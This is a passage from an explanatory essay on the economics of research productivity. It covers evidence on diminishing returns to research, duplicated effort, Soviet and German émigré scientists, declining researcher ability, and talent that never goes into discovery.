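Chips, corn and heart disease are long-established subjects of research, which may bias the results. Bloom and colleagues also looked into several other technologies, including solar panels, artificial light and human genome sequencing, but left them out because they couldn't measure the research effort. Sequencing became cheaper very quickly, so research productivity may well have fallen more in the cases they included than in those they left out.

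Guzey and colleagues go further and doubt that studying any set of established fields could show whether research as a whole is becoming less productive. A century ago, someone studying computing would have had to look at mechanical gears or vacuum tubes. Research on vacuum tubes may have reached steeply diminishing returns, but engineers moved on to transistors. If researchers open new fields fast enough, productivity can fall in every field without falling for research as a whole.

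Bloom and colleagues included the whole economy to address this possibility. If new fields made up for the exhaustion of old ones, national growth should have kept pace with research effort, but it didn't. They acknowledge that this inference could fail if all the additional researchers worked on improving existing products while a constant number kept inventing new kinds of product as productively as ever. They think this unlikely, since it is hard to see why firms would expand every kind of research except the one whose returns were holding up. That seems right, although the argument relies on productivity growth, their least reliable measure.

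Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline in research productivity, according to the research blog Nintil. An essay in an OECD book cites a review by Clancy of broader measures of technological progress in agriculture. These measures also show a slowdown, which changes in climate or pests do not easily explain.

### More patents and less growth

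Productivity growth could also slow because firms gain less from their ideas. Fort and colleagues offer some evidence for this, because patents in their data have grown faster than R&D and still predict firms' growth.

The decline is in the growth that remains after accounting for patents. Suppose a firm used to grow by 2 percent a year when its patenting did not change and now grows by 1 percent, while each increase in patenting still adds as much growth as before. Total growth falls, and so does growth divided by research effort. Bloom and colleagues would record this as falling research productivity, even though the firm's researchers are as good at inventing as they ever were.

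Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that a huge number of artificial researchers could make up for each researcher contributing less, but if the problem arises after the research is done, they might produce a great many inventions and much less growth than people hope for.

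Patents per dollar of research fell for decades before they rose, which is one reason for caution. Economists in the early 1990s were trying to explain the fall, which was part of the puzzle that led Kortum to his search model. The fall and later rise may reflect changes in how readily firms apply for patents, as well as in how easily they invent things. The steady link between patents and growth is evidence against a change in firms' readiness to apply, but only for the later period.

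Both papers find that growth per unit of research has fallen, but they differ on whether the fall occurs in the research itself or after it. On the narrower question of whether more researchers produce more knowledge, Fort and colleagues give the more hopeful answer.

### Papers that displace their predecessors

Citations provide separate evidence. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) measures whether later work that cites a paper also cites the earlier work that paper built on. A paper scores close to 1 if later work cites only it, because it has in a sense replaced its predecessors, and close to −1 if later work nearly always cites both, because it has added to an existing line of work. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score fell steeply over several decades in every broad field, but the number of highly disruptive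 works stayed roughly constant. Since the number of researchers rose greatly, this resembles the pattern in Bloom and colleagues, where a growing research effort produces steady output.

*Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the trend to missing data. Databases list no references for some works, especially older ones. Such a work gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be recorded as citing both it and its predecessors. As record-keeping improves, these false perfect scores become rarer and the average falls, even if science hasn't changed. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when they exclude such works.

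Even if they are right about that, the original figures overstated the decline, and the rest is hard to interpret. Reference lists have grown longer, so an author who cites a new paper is more likely to cite its predecessors too. A paper can also add a great deal to knowledge without displacing earlier work. The citation data are therefore much weaker evidence of falling research productivity than the data on crops or chips.

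### A smaller return that is still positive

Research productivity is an average, and additional researchers can still produce new knowledge when it falls. If λ is 1, doubling the number of chip researchers in 2014 would at first have doubled the rate of progress, just as it would have in 1971, but it would have required adding 18 times as many people.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Progress in chips would have slowed from 35 percent a year to about 9 percent by 2014, and chip density would have risen roughly a thousandfold over the period. Research effort actually grew 18-fold, and density rose about three-million-fold, assuming it doubled every two years.

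Evidence on public spending also suggests a return well above zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, note that recent US budget cuts mostly spared non-defence research. They conclude that future cuts to this research could harm productivity and growth more than the recent cuts did.

Growth need not slow when research productivity falls. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short essay, argues that as ideas get harder to find, people also get better at finding them and put more resources into the search, so growth depends on the balance. Growth has sped up over most of history, so the gains in ability and resources must usually have outweighed the growing difficulty.

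The balance now looks less favourable. The number of researchers worldwide has been growing by 4.4 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years rather than every 13. If the US economy's β of 3.4 held for the world, with λ at 1, this growth in researchers would sustain productivity growth of about 1.3 percent a year, slightly below the US average since the 1930s.

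## Why each added researcher may add less

Bloom and colleagues measured how far research productivity has fallen, but they set λ to 1, which limits what their results can show about the cause. The cause matters for predicting what a surge of new researchers would achieve. Duplicated work and competition for readers get worse as more people work at the same time, so they push λ below 1. Learning a subject takes longer as the stock of ideas grows, so this effect is part of β. A fall in the average ability of researchers depends on the share of the workforce doing research, and it should stop when that share stops rising.

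### Duplicated work

In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, use this case to show how easily scientists can miss a result already in print.

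Other duplication is deliberate. Suppose a discovery is worth $10 million to whoever makes it first, and one team is already certain to make it within a few years. A second, equally good team can join for $3 million. It has an even chance of winning, so its expected prize is $5 million, which is more than the cost, and it joins. The discovery may come a little sooner, but most of the $3 million pays for work that the first team would have done anyway.

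A simple example shows how duplication produces a λ below 1. Suppose a field has 100 open problems, each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others picked, and everyone solves their problem within a year.

| Researchers | Different problems solved | Gain from the latest doubling | λ over that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | | |
| 50 | 39 | 78 percent | 0.83 |
| 100 | 63 | 60 percent | 0.68 |
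| 200 | 87 | 37 percent | 0.45 |
| 400 | 98 | 13 percent | 0.18 |

λ is not constant here. It starts close to 1 and falls towards zero as the field fills up. Real researchers can do better than this by telling one another what they are working on, and worse by all rushing to the most fashionable problem. The list of problems can also grow. If each discovery raises new questions, a field can absorb many more people before they get in one another's way.

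### Soviet mathematicians in American departments

Duplication is hard to measure directly, partly because researchers who are beaten to a result often publish nothing. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a test of a broader kind of crowding, in which many able people suddenly enter the same fields.

For decades the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of some 12,200 active Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. They had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians.

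The newcomers amounted to about 1 percent of the 29,392 American mathematicians in the study, but they concentrated on the subjects they knew. They soon wrote about 12 percent of the papers published in the United States in the ten fields in which Soviet mathematicians had been strongest relative to Americans. Their share stayed below 4 percent in the ten fields in which Americans had been relatively strongest.

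Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of fields, and compared how their output changed after 1992. The Americans could hardly have chosen their fields with this in mind, since almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to fall. A perfect match reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year compared with no correlation. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. But this compares extremes, and the closest match among the ten most published Americans was a correlation of 0.63, so most people's losses must have been much smaller than a third.

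The quarter of American mathematicians whose interests were most like the Soviets' also wrote about 18 percent fewer papers that reached the top tenth by citations, so higher quality did not make up for the smaller quantity. For the top 1 percent of papers, the estimated fall is smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from no change. A perfect match with Soviet interests raised the chance that a mathematician would stop publishing in any given year by about half, and the effect was far larger for people in the first ten years of their careers than for more senior mathematicians.

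The émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans didn't write, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. Taken at face value, this would put λ near zero, but the number of paid posts didn't grow much either. In 1991, 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all of them refused. If a department hires a Soviet mathematician in place of an American one, it may have a better mathematician, but it has no more research effort than before.

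Researchers also compete for a limited number of journal pages. Borjas and Doran find that mathematicians' output fell where many émigrés arrived to compete for jobs, and also where Soviet authors competed for space in the journals. They can't tell whether a mathematician who stopped publishing had run out of good results or had merely lost out to better ones.

Counting papers also misses part of the benefit. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it before a Soviet visitor helped him. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. The study is good evidence that a field with a fixed number of jobs and journal pages won't publish much more when many able researchers join it, but it is much weaker evidence about a field where the number of jobs grows with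 the number of researchers.

### The time it takes to reach the frontier

Researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. (He is not the Jones whose growth models appear in earlier sections.) Researchers can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower subject, but both have drawbacks.

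Someone who finishes training at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years to make discoveries. If training lasts until 30, they lose an eighth of those years. Narrow training avoids this loss but makes researchers depend on one another. When a problem that one person could once have solved needs three specialists, output per person falls unless the team is at least three times as fast or solves something more valuable.

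If this is right, inventors should make their first invention at an older age, specialise more, and work in larger teams. An earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005), tests six such predictions on records of individual inventors and finds evidence consistent with all of them. The same mechanism could explain why doctorates take longer and why academics increasingly write papers together.

These trends are suggestive, but each could have another cause. Students may stay longer in graduate school because jobs are scarce. Teams may have grown because email made it easier to work with people far away, or because modern experiments need more people. These explanations are hard to separate because the changes happened gradually over decades.

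The opening of Soviet mathematics offers a better test, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians much more to learn in some subjects and very little in others, and because theoretical mathematicians need no laboratories. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* finds that after 1990, teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work than in those where they had done little, as the burden of knowledge predicts.

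The opening brought rivals and possible partners as well as knowledge, so new knowledge may not explain all of the growth in teams. New partners probably explain only a little of it. In Borjas and Doran's data, just 5.7 percent of the Americans whose interests were most like those of the Soviets ever wrote a paper with an émigré. Competition for jobs may have mattered more, if it pushed Americans to work together. Larger teams also show only that mathematicians reorganised their work when they had more to learn, not that each of them discovered less as a result.

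*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this mechanism while arguing that something other than finding ideas has become harder. For example, scientific institutions may be wasting the extra resources they receive, or ideas may face growing barriers to becoming products. Either could be true even if the burden of knowledge is real, so neither alone counts against it.

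The burden of knowledge depends on how much there is to know, not on how many people know it, so it would not at first reduce the benefit of suddenly doubling the number of trained researchers. But it makes doubling their number slower and more expensive, because each new person has to learn from the beginning. A copy of a trained AI system, by contrast, starts with everything the original has learned.

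### Who enters research first

The share of American workers doing research rose from about 0.6 percent in 1960 to 1.4 percent in 2017. If the most gifted people were already researchers in 1960, the expansion must have brought in less gifted ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent over this period. In a later version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate a fall of 53 percent between 1960 and 2021.

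Nobody measured the ability of researchers in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Researchers who left for other kinds of work between 2010 and 2015 earned about 5 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. Salaries should also become more unequal in a profession that takes in weaker people while keeping its strong ones, and researchers' salaries did become much more unequal after 1960. Ekerdt and Wu then calculate how far average ability would have had to fall to produce these patterns.

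Almost all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the growth of higher education. Many more people go to college now than in 1960, so the graduates whom laboratories hire from are less exceptional on average. Graduates have also become less likely to go into research, which on its own would have slightly raised researchers' average ability.

Unlike the diminishing returns from a λ below 1, the fall in average ability happens only while research takes a growing share of the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call it a transitional form of diminishing returns. Suppose a country's population doubles while researchers remain 1.4 percent of its workers. The country now has twice as many researchers, so duplication may get worse. But it also has twice as many gifted people, so the average researcher is as able as before.

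Growth forecasts will be too low if they treat a transitional decline as permanent. When Ekerdt and Wu treat all researchers as equally able, their data imply a β of 1.8. Allowing for the fall in ability makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, which corresponds to a β of about 1. In a simple growth model, this adds half a percentage point to annual growth.

Dividing research spending by average graduate pay, as Bloom and colleagues do, corrects for a field that hires people who earn less than other graduates, but not for a decline in ability among graduates in general. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million and a person of a given ability earns $100,000, so the laboratory can hire 1,000 such people. If the average graduate becomes half as able and earns half as much, the same $100 million counts as 2,000 researchers, although it buys no more ability in total than before.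 With such a decline, the method overstates both the growth of research effort and the fall in research productivity.

Some evidence doesn't depend on pay. In two large surveys that followed young Americans from 1979 and from 1997, those who became scientists or engineers had lower scores on a standard aptitude test in the later survey, while other workers showed no such decline. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could also explain this gap, because it would make newer inventors less productive early in their careers. They also cite Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2020), who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the country expanded its doctoral programmes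 after 2002.

Universities seem able to identify promising researchers early. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, which follows applicants to the economics doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), finds that the admissions committee's rankings predicted their later research success very well. If programmes admit the best applicants first, additional places go to people with weaker prospects. Some of these people may not stay in research for long. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, finds that more able authors have longer publishing careers, so a drop in ability among new researchers should be smaller among experienced ones.

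The size of Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is less certain than its direction, because it depends heavily on the spread of researchers' pay. If the measured increase in that spread were 1 percent smaller, the estimated fall in ability would be about 0.8 percent smaller. Pay has become more unequal in much of the American economy, and part of the reason may be that employers now pay more for the same difference in skill. If so, part of the estimated fall in ability did not happen. Ekerdt and Wu do rule out some other explanations for the wider spread, such as an ageing profession, since the spread grew by about as much among researchers aged 35 or younger.

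A country with 1.4 percent of its workers in research can still have untapped talent, since many gifted people never consider research. The problem of declining talent does not arise with copies of a single AI system, which are all equally able.

### Grants that become salaries

Extra research funding can raise scientists' pay instead of increasing the amount of research. Training a scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly spends more, laboratories have to compete for existing scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of American scientists and engineers. He calculated that estimates that ignore this effect may overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30 to 50 percent.

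If a government raises spending by 10 percent and pay rises by 3 percent, for instance, research effort rises by less than 7 percent. The added researchers may be as productive as existing ones, but their number grows by less than spending does. Over time, higher pay should attract more people into science, though if Ekerdt and Wu are right, they will tend to be less able than those already there. For this reason, Akcigit and his co-authors argue that research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict, and that governments can make them more effective by subsidising education too.

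### Too many papers to read

A discovery can also go to waste because nobody notices it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest two ways this could happen as a field grows. Readers who can't keep up may fall back on famous papers and judge new work by how it relates to them. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they may draw attention away from one another before any can build a following.

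Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that citations are more concentrated in larger fields. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 44 percent to just over 20 percent. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

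New papers in large fields are also less disruptive by Park and colleagues' citation measure. The table's last column multiplies the field's size by its share of highly disruptive papers.

| Papers published in the field per year | Share that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | Share that are highly disruptive (top 5 percent of all papers) | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
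| 1,000 | 49 percent | 8.8 percent | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27 percent | 3.6 percent | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13 percent | 0.6 percent | 600 |

Chu and Evans's figures suggest that as a field publishes more papers, it produces more highly disruptive ones, but the return on each extra paper falls steeply. A field that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year produces about four times as many highly disruptive papers, and growing to 100,000 raises that number by about another two thirds. This supports a milder conclusion than the one Chu and Evans draw, which is that the growing number of papers may slow fundamental progress.

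Even the milder conclusion needs some caution. Missing reference lists make old papers look more disruptive than they were, as Holst and colleagues showed, and fields were generally smaller when those papers came out. A field may also settle on a few central works because it has matured and found good ones, rather than because it has become crowded. In a supplement, Chu and Evans try to separate size from age by allowing for differences between subjects and over time. They find that a tenfold increase in papers then raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, compared with about 0.25 in the simple comparison between small and large fields. Well over half of the pattern therefore seems to have other causes.

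The supplement also examines whether individual authors change their citation habits as their field grows, which is a better test of the theory about overwhelmed readers. In electrical engineering, a tenfold growth of the field makes a given author about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 1 percent. The effect is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the overall rise of 8 points.

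Most scientists read the work in their own specialty rather than trying to follow a field the size of electrical engineering. A new idea may transform that specialty without ever reaching the field's list of 50 most-cited papers. Chu and Evans acknowledge that progress may now occur within specialties, but they could not classify papers precisely enough to measure it.

### German chemists and American patents

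Sometimes a small number of newcomers makes a large difference. After 1933 the Nazi government drove Jewish scientists out of German universities, and some of the chemists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with that in the fields of other German chemists. American inventors' patents increased by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

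Chemists may have found it easier to get to America if their fields were about to boom there. To address this possible objection, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, which American prospects are unlikely to have influenced. They again found a substantial increase. In an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they explain that they chose chemistry because patents capture chemical inventions unusually well. Émigré physicists, some of whom worked on the atomic bomb, produced knowledge that was often secret and rarely patented.

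Neither established American chemists nor established mathematicians became more productive when the émigrés arrived. Even the established mathematicians who wrote papers with Soviet émigrés produced no more highly cited work than before. The results in the two fields look opposite because other researchers responded differently. In chemistry, the émigrés attracted new researchers into their fields, and these researchers account for the extra patents, while in mathematics, young Americans in the émigrés' fields stopped publishing.

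Both groups of émigrés brought knowledge that Americans lacked, so new knowledge alone can't explain the different outcomes. The most likely reason is that chemistry had room for more people. A chemist could work for a company and file patents without taking anyone's university post or journal pages, while American mathematicians were competing for a fixed number of both. The 31 percent may overstate the country's total gain. If some of the new researchers would otherwise have worked in other branches of chemistry, those branches lost some of what the émigrés' fields gained.

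Émigrés may also have had a larger effect on students than on colleagues. In the United States, the students of Soviet émigrés published more than other students from the same universities. Borjas and Doran also describe two studies by Waldinger of Germany after its émigrés left. Doctoral students who lost eminent supervisors had worse careers, but professors who lost eminent colleagues were no less productive. An able newcomer who teaches may therefore contribute much that doesn't appear for a decade or more. But teaching doesn't remove the limit on posts. In American mathematics, the émigrés' students gained less than was lost by students whose American supervisors worked in fields similar to the émigrés'.

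### Medical grants and company patents

Research funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is another favourable example. Diseases with more promising science may attract more money, so a simple comparison of grants and patents would be misleading. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, avoid this problem by using how the agency awards grants. Panels of scientists score the proposals in a branch of science, but separate institutes, each with its own diseases and budget, decide how many to fund. Of two proposals of similar quality, one can therefore be funded and the other rejected because their institutes have different amounts of money left.

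Azoulay and his co-authors found that an additional $10 million in grants led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. These patents built on the publicly funded research but were not held by the grant recipients. The extra research probably displaced little company research because it was of a different kind. A company has little reason to pay for basic biology that its competitors can use just as well, so such fields tend to have fewer researchers than would be worthwhile.

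The estimate is of the return per dollar, which is hard to convert into a return per researcher. Grants also pay for equipment and materials, and Goolsbee's findings suggest that some of the money went into higher salaries. Each added researcher may therefore have cost more, and contributed more, than the ratio of dollars to patents suggests.

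## Ability that is not directed at discovery

Very few people do research. ALECSO's *Number of researchers per million inhabitants by region*, a table from the Arab League's organisation for education and science, gives a world average of 1,244 per million in 2019, or about one person in 800. The number of researchers has since grown faster than the population, so the figure had probably reached about 1,500 per million by 2023. That is 0.15 percent of humanity, or some 12 million people. (The UN Statistics Division counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one.)

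In 2019 North America and Western Europe had 4,461 researchers per million people, and Arab countries had 638. The least developed countries have about 66, according to IYBSSD 2022, the website of an international year for the basic sciences. If the whole world had as many researchers per person as North America and Western Europe, it would have 3.6 times as many researchers. Women made up 31.1 percent of researchers in 2022, according to IRDR's *ISC Launches Global Report "Towards Gender Equality in Scientific Organizations"* (2026). If women did research at the same rate as men, there would be 38 percent more researchers.

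These figures alone don't prove that ability is being wasted. Research might already employ most of the people who would be good at it, and the apparent fall in the average ability of American researchers as their numbers grew could be evidence of this. To find out, economists have studied what became of people who showed promise early.

### Children who could have become inventors

*Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors. Children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The gaps by race and sex were similarly large.

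Bell and his co-authors used New York City school records to check how much early differences in ability explain why richer children are more likely than poorer children to become inventors. Mathematics scores in third grade, when children are eight or nine, accounted for a little under a third of the gap. Children with the highest scores were much more likely than others to become inventors, but mainly if their parents were rich.

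Contact with inventors seems to explain a good part of the rest. Bell and colleagues found that children are more likely to invent if they grow up in an innovative area or if their families know inventors. Such children usually have other advantages too, such as good schools or rich parents, but those can't easily explain why they tend to invent in the same fields as the inventors around them. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, are especially likely to patent a medical device. Girls invent more in a field if they grow up near women who invent in it, but growing up near male inventors makes no such difference to them.

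Bell and his co-authors calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. If inventors stand in for research effort and λ is 0.75, four times as many would produce 2.8 times as many ideas a year. With a return to research of 0.29, the figure given earlier for the US economy, the level of technology would eventually be about 50 percent higher. That is an upper limit, since not everyone who could invent would want to, and somebody would have to do the work these people do now. Even a fraction of that gain would be large, and it would come from people who are already alive.

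### Equal scores, unequal careers

A third-grade test is a crude guide to who could do original work. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils, is a much better guide. Its gold medallists are about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who competed between 1981 and 2000 and had the same score. Those from low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 percent fewer citations.

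Everyone in a given year tried the same problems, which makes this comparison unusually direct. It may understate the loss, because a teenager from a poor country may be more gifted than a well-coached rival with the same score, and because the data leave out pupils at schools where the contest is unknown. But a contestant who became an outstanding engineer counts as a loss to mathematics, which is not necessarily a loss to discovery.

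*The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) examines barriers by race and sex across the whole economy. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. Hsieh and his co-authors assume that the groups' relative inborn talent for these professions did not change. If so, many talented women and black men must have been doing other work in 1960. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, finished near the top of her class at Stanford's law school in 1952, but the only job a private firm would offer her was as a legal secretary.

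"The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth" estimates that better matching of people to occupations accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the growth in US output per person between 1960 and 2010. Most of those people were not researchers, so this is only indirect evidence about discovery. But it does bear on the measured fall in research productivity, because Bloom and colleagues credit all productivity growth to research. If part of that growth came from hiring better doctors and managers, research contributed less than they assume, and its productivity has probably fallen further since 1960 than they estimate.

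Even if these studies are right, the average ability of researchers could still have fallen as their numbers grew, because many of the children whom Bell and his co-authors count as lost inventors never had enough contact with research to become researchers.

### Better pay for other work

Ability can also go to waste in people who had every opportunity. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive*, argues that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in which activities reward them. A Roman of good family could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office, but commerce and industry lowered his standing. In one Roman story, a craftsman showed the emperor Tiberius a kind of glass that did not break, and the emperor had him killed because he feared it would make gold worthless. In imperial China, an ambitious man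 did best to spend years studying classical texts for the examinations that led to official posts. Both societies produced remarkable inventions, but they gave able people little reason to develop them or put them to use.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, build a model of this choice in which the most able people go where a small advantage in ability earns a much larger income. If they start firms, they introduce better techniques, others copy them, and the economy grows. If they turn to rent seeking, which is getting hold of wealth that other people have produced, they become rich without making the economy richer. To test this, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny compared countries and found that those with a larger share of engineering students grew faster, while those with a larger share of law students grew more slowly.

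The comparison is rather weak evidence. A country with expanding industries will train more engineers, and some lawyers help inventors profit from their work. Baumol's cases are illustrations he chose to fit his thesis. Rewards probably matter, but we can't tell from these papers how much.

Bell and his co-authors suspect that rewards matter less than contact with inventors. In their model, cutting taxes on inventors' incomes achieves less than introducing more children to invention, because people who have never thought of becoming inventors do not respond to what inventors earn. Rewards and contact may matter for different people. A gifted child in a poor district may never hear of research as a career, whereas a physics graduate who leaves a leading university for a bank already knows about it.

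### Creativity that keeps things as they are

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, has a more radical view of wasted ability. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that for most of human existence, people used their creativity to keep their culture unchanged.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, starts from imitation, with the example of someone watching an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. The learner can't reproduce this by repeating the movements, because the next piece of wood will have a different shape. He has to work out what each step is for, and since most first guesses are wrong, he also has to find and correct his mistakes. Deutsch holds that people discover new things by the same process of guessing and correcting, but that for most of prehistory each generation used it only to reconstruct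 what its parents knew. In a passage of the book that the blogger Eliason copied out, he writes that creativity was "used to acquire existing knowledge, not to create new knowledge".

If people had also used this ability to innovate, even by accident, each improvement should have made others possible. Instead, hardly anything changed for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch concludes that early societies must have suppressed innovation very effectively. He thinks adults trained children so relentlessly that the children grew up unable even to want anything new. Ideas last longest when people pass them on unchanged, and one way to keep an idea unchanged is to punish anyone who alters or questions it. Deutsch calls ideas that survive this way anti-rational memes, where a meme is any idea that spreads from person to person. Rational memes survive because people who examine them critically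 keep finding them useful.

In Deutsch's account, rapid progress needs a society that allows criticism. Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* cites his contrast between Athens, where criticism flourished, and Sparta, which suppressed change. Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook* quotes him attributing all progress to a single activity, "the quest for what I call good explanations". The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he describes science as "seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticizing and testing them", and contrasts this with extracting theories from data. On his view, people add to knowledge when they notice a problem, propose an answer and let others criticize it.

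The part about prehistory is the most speculative. Progress can be very slow without being suppressed. If a band of a few dozen people improved its tools by 0.01 percent a year, the tools would take about 7,000 years to become twice as good, and nobody would notice a change in their lifetime. In a review of the book, the blogger at Bayesian Investor doubts that hunter-gatherer societies were static, since they may have been accumulating knowledge faster than any earlier species had.

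Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) reject the starting point, arguing in *Innovation in the collective brain* that innovation comes from many connected people learning from one another. According to a London School of Economics summary, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), people did well by eating what successful people ate and hunting with the tools they used, "without necessarily understanding why". New techniques came from lucky accidents, small improvements and the mixing of ideas.

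Copying may also have been the sensible choice. In *Infinite Stupidity*, the evolutionary biologist Pagel points out that innovation is extremely hard and that a few ideas can serve many people, so copiers can do better than innovators. He worries that the internet is strengthening this effect, because fewer people need to innovate when they are better connected.

If Muthukrishna and Henrich are right, a larger and better-connected population should produce more innovations even if nobody sets out to discover anything, whereas if Deutsch is right, such a population may only preserve the old culture more reliably. Both could be partly right. Fire-making and cooking may well have improved by lucky accident, but it is hard to see how anyone could have arrived at quantum theory by accident while copying a successful neighbour.

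### Would more minds help?

Deutsch's account suggests a sceptical argument about adding researchers. Billions of people can create knowledge, yet they make few discoveries, so a shortage of minds can't be holding discovery back. More minds will not help unless something directs them at discovery.

Deutsch does not go that far. In a footnote to the 2019 essay, he agrees with the writer Matt Ridley that a larger population speeds up progress, but adds that this "has never yet been the biggest factor". His example is ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world at the time.

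The sceptical argument is weaker than it seems, because research effort depends on both the number of people and the share of their time spent on discovery. If the share stays at 0.15 percent, twice as many people still do twice as much research. Additional people add nothing only if none of them work on discovery. Because the share is so low, however, there is much to gain from raising it. An increase from 0.15 to 0.3 percent would add as many researchers as another eight billion people would at the present share.

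The example of Athens supports Deutsch up to a point. The city and its territory had a few hundred thousand inhabitants, a tiny part of the world's population, and they contributed far more than their share to philosophy, drama and political thought. Numbers clearly can't explain that. But Deutsch picked Athens because of what it achieved, and a fair test would also count the tolerant cities that achieved nothing memorable. (The Athenians also put Socrates to death, partly for what he taught.)

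People who aren't researchers also make some discoveries. A nurse who finds a better way to organise a ward has solved a new problem, though statisticians won't record it. Much human creativity goes into problems like this. The solutions can be valuable even if they never spread, but then they add little to the stock of ideas that everyone can use.

### Researchers who work on the wrong things

People who are paid to do research may not be looking for anything very new either. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded in 2023, the podcaster Joseph Walker asks Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker whether ideas must be getting harder to find, given how much progress has slowed. Pinker answers that difficulty and culture probably both play a part, since people tend to solve the easier problems first and American education has become less committed to excellence.

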